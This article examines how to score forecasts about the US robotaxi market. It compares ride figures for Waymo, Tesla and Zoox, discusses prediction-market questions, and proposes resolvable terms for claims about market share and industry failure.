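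The result of a bet on "progress" would depend on which measure the two men agreed on. Waymo leads nationally on rides, miles, cities and cars, while Tesla leads on cars registered in Texas and perhaps on how fast it is growing.

Manifold's *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* has much more precise terms. Nobody in the car may touch the controls or watch the road in case they need to take over. The trip must cover a real distance, and it can't be on a fixed track such as the tunnels under Las Vegas. Unsupervised rides in customers' own Teslas would count. If the companies don't report results, the organiser can wait until January 2028 and then make an informed guess.

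Traders gave Tesla a 15% chance of winning in March 2026 and 13% in the spring. Tesla will almost certainly lose, because Waymo will have given about 25 million rides in 2026 and Tesla perhaps 1.3 million without staff, even on a generous reading of its mileage.

The traders argued about how many cars Tesla really had in its fleet. One argued that the crowd-sourced tracker must be missing many Teslas, because it had found only 139 of about 200 Waymos in Austin and 67 of 1,000 in the Bay Area. He expected Tesla to be able to remove its drivers in California within about four months, which it hasn't done. A sceptic put Tesla's chance well under 10% and was right, though he also relied on a projection that Waymo would reach a million rides a week by the end of the year.

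In April 2025 the sceptic predicted that Tesla wouldn't reach Level 4 without lidar, radar, detailed maps and remote assistance. He later added another year of AI progress as an alternative, and told readers to treat the addition as "cope". In January 2026 he said he would be proved wrong if Tesla managed with cameras alone by that summer. Tesla had small driverless fleets in Texas and Florida by July, so on his own terms he probably was wrong. Brooks has never said what would prove him wrong about Tesla.

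Metaculus also has a question that runs one year past Brooks's deadline. Barnett's page shows a 66% chance that, by January 2037, Tesla will have been the first company with a million Level 4 cars able to drive on over 90% of public roads in the contiguous United States. That forecast directly contradicts Brooks, and it looks too high because Tesla would have to meet both the fleet and road requirements before any other company.

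### Testable versions of the 2025 forecast

Nobody can mark "No one else matters" as it stands, but it is possible to write versions that someone could.

| Version | Position in early December 2026 | When it can be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo is first and Zoox second by paid driverless rides | Waymo is first, but Tesla is ahead of Zoox | Now for 2026; early 2036 for 2035 |
| No other operator has 10% of paid driverless rides in a calendar year | Holds, with Tesla at about 5% | Every year until 2036 |
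| Driverless rides stop if Waymo and Zoox both fail | Neither has failed | Only if both fail |
| The operator whose cars need least help makes the most money | Nobody publishes both figures | Only if the companies disclose them |

The ranking for 2026 is already settled. Zoox began charging on 10 August, as Claims Journal had reported it would, and Nevada lets it run 100 vehicles. Even if each vehicle gave 21 rides a day through 31 December, Zoox would total about 300,000 rides. Tesla had probably passed that by mid-October, since the 3.1 million miles in its safety report amount to about 380,000 rides at Waymo's ratio of miles to rides. Brooks's forecast for second place is therefore wrong for the first of its ten years. He could still be right about 2035, and it would be fair to score him on that year alone, because he forecast where the industry would end up.

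The result of the 10% version depends heavily on the period measured. Tesla has about 5% of rides for 2026 as a whole but had around 14% in November, so Brooks is right about the full year but would already have been wrong if the question had covered only the last month of the year. If Tesla keeps its November share, it will exceed 10% for the year in 2027. The threshold is arbitrary, and Brooks could object that a company with a tenth of the market doesn't determine what happens to the market.

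Brooks's claim about a halt may never be tested, because it applies only if both Waymo and Zoox fail. Suppose Waymo has a 20% chance of failing by 2035 and Zoox has a 50% chance. The chance that both fail would be 10% if the failures were independent, and 20% if Waymo's failure always caused Zoox to fail too. There would then be at least an 80% chance that nobody learns whether Brooks was right. These odds are illustrative, but any reasonable ones give a similar result.

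The claim still needs defined terms so that it can be scored if both companies fail. Manifold's *Will Waymo's driverless robotaxi service/technology be sold or abandoned* defines failure well. Waymo fails if Alphabet sells control of it to a competitor, if Alphabet or Waymo announces that it is giving up on Level 4 for the immediate future, or if all public rides end. A stock-market listing doesn't count. "Halt" could then mean that no company was selling driverless rides in the United States two years after the second failure.

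Brooks's harsher claim is more likely to be tested. He said other companies would find it nearly impossible to raise money if either Waymo or Zoox failed. For example, if Amazon closed Zoox in 2028, one could check whether any operator other than Waymo raised $1 billion over the next two years.

### What a question about market share has to fix

A usable question might be "In calendar year 2030, will any operator other than Waymo and Zoox provide at least 10% of paid rides in the United States in cars with no employee aboard?" The word "paid" excludes demonstrations, and "no employee aboard" rules out an employee in the passenger seat, which caused problems for the Manifold market in 2025. The terms should also allow remote advice and specify how to treat brief remote driving, which Tesla permits at low speed.

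The terms should also define "operator." Motional's rides on Uber's app should count for Motional, because the question is about operators rather than apps. The terms should cover mergers too, since Phillips reported that bettors in September put the chance of Tesla and SpaceX merging at nearly 50%. They should say that a successor company inherits the rides, and what happens if Waymo or Zoox buys a rival, since the 10% might then disappear even if passengers kept riding in the same cars.

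The hardest part of scoring these forecasts is deciding whose numbers to use. Road to Autonomy has projected that Waymo will pass two million paid trips a month in California by the first quarter of 2027, and anyone can check that against state filings due at the end of April. No such filing exists for the whole country, and Tesla publishes miles rather than rides, with definitions that change. A national question therefore needs a list of acceptable sources in order of preference, a method for converting miles into rides, and a date after which a named person decides the outcome or everybody gets their stake back. Barnett's question on whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024 took until 18 February 2025 to resolve, even though the answer was plainly no.
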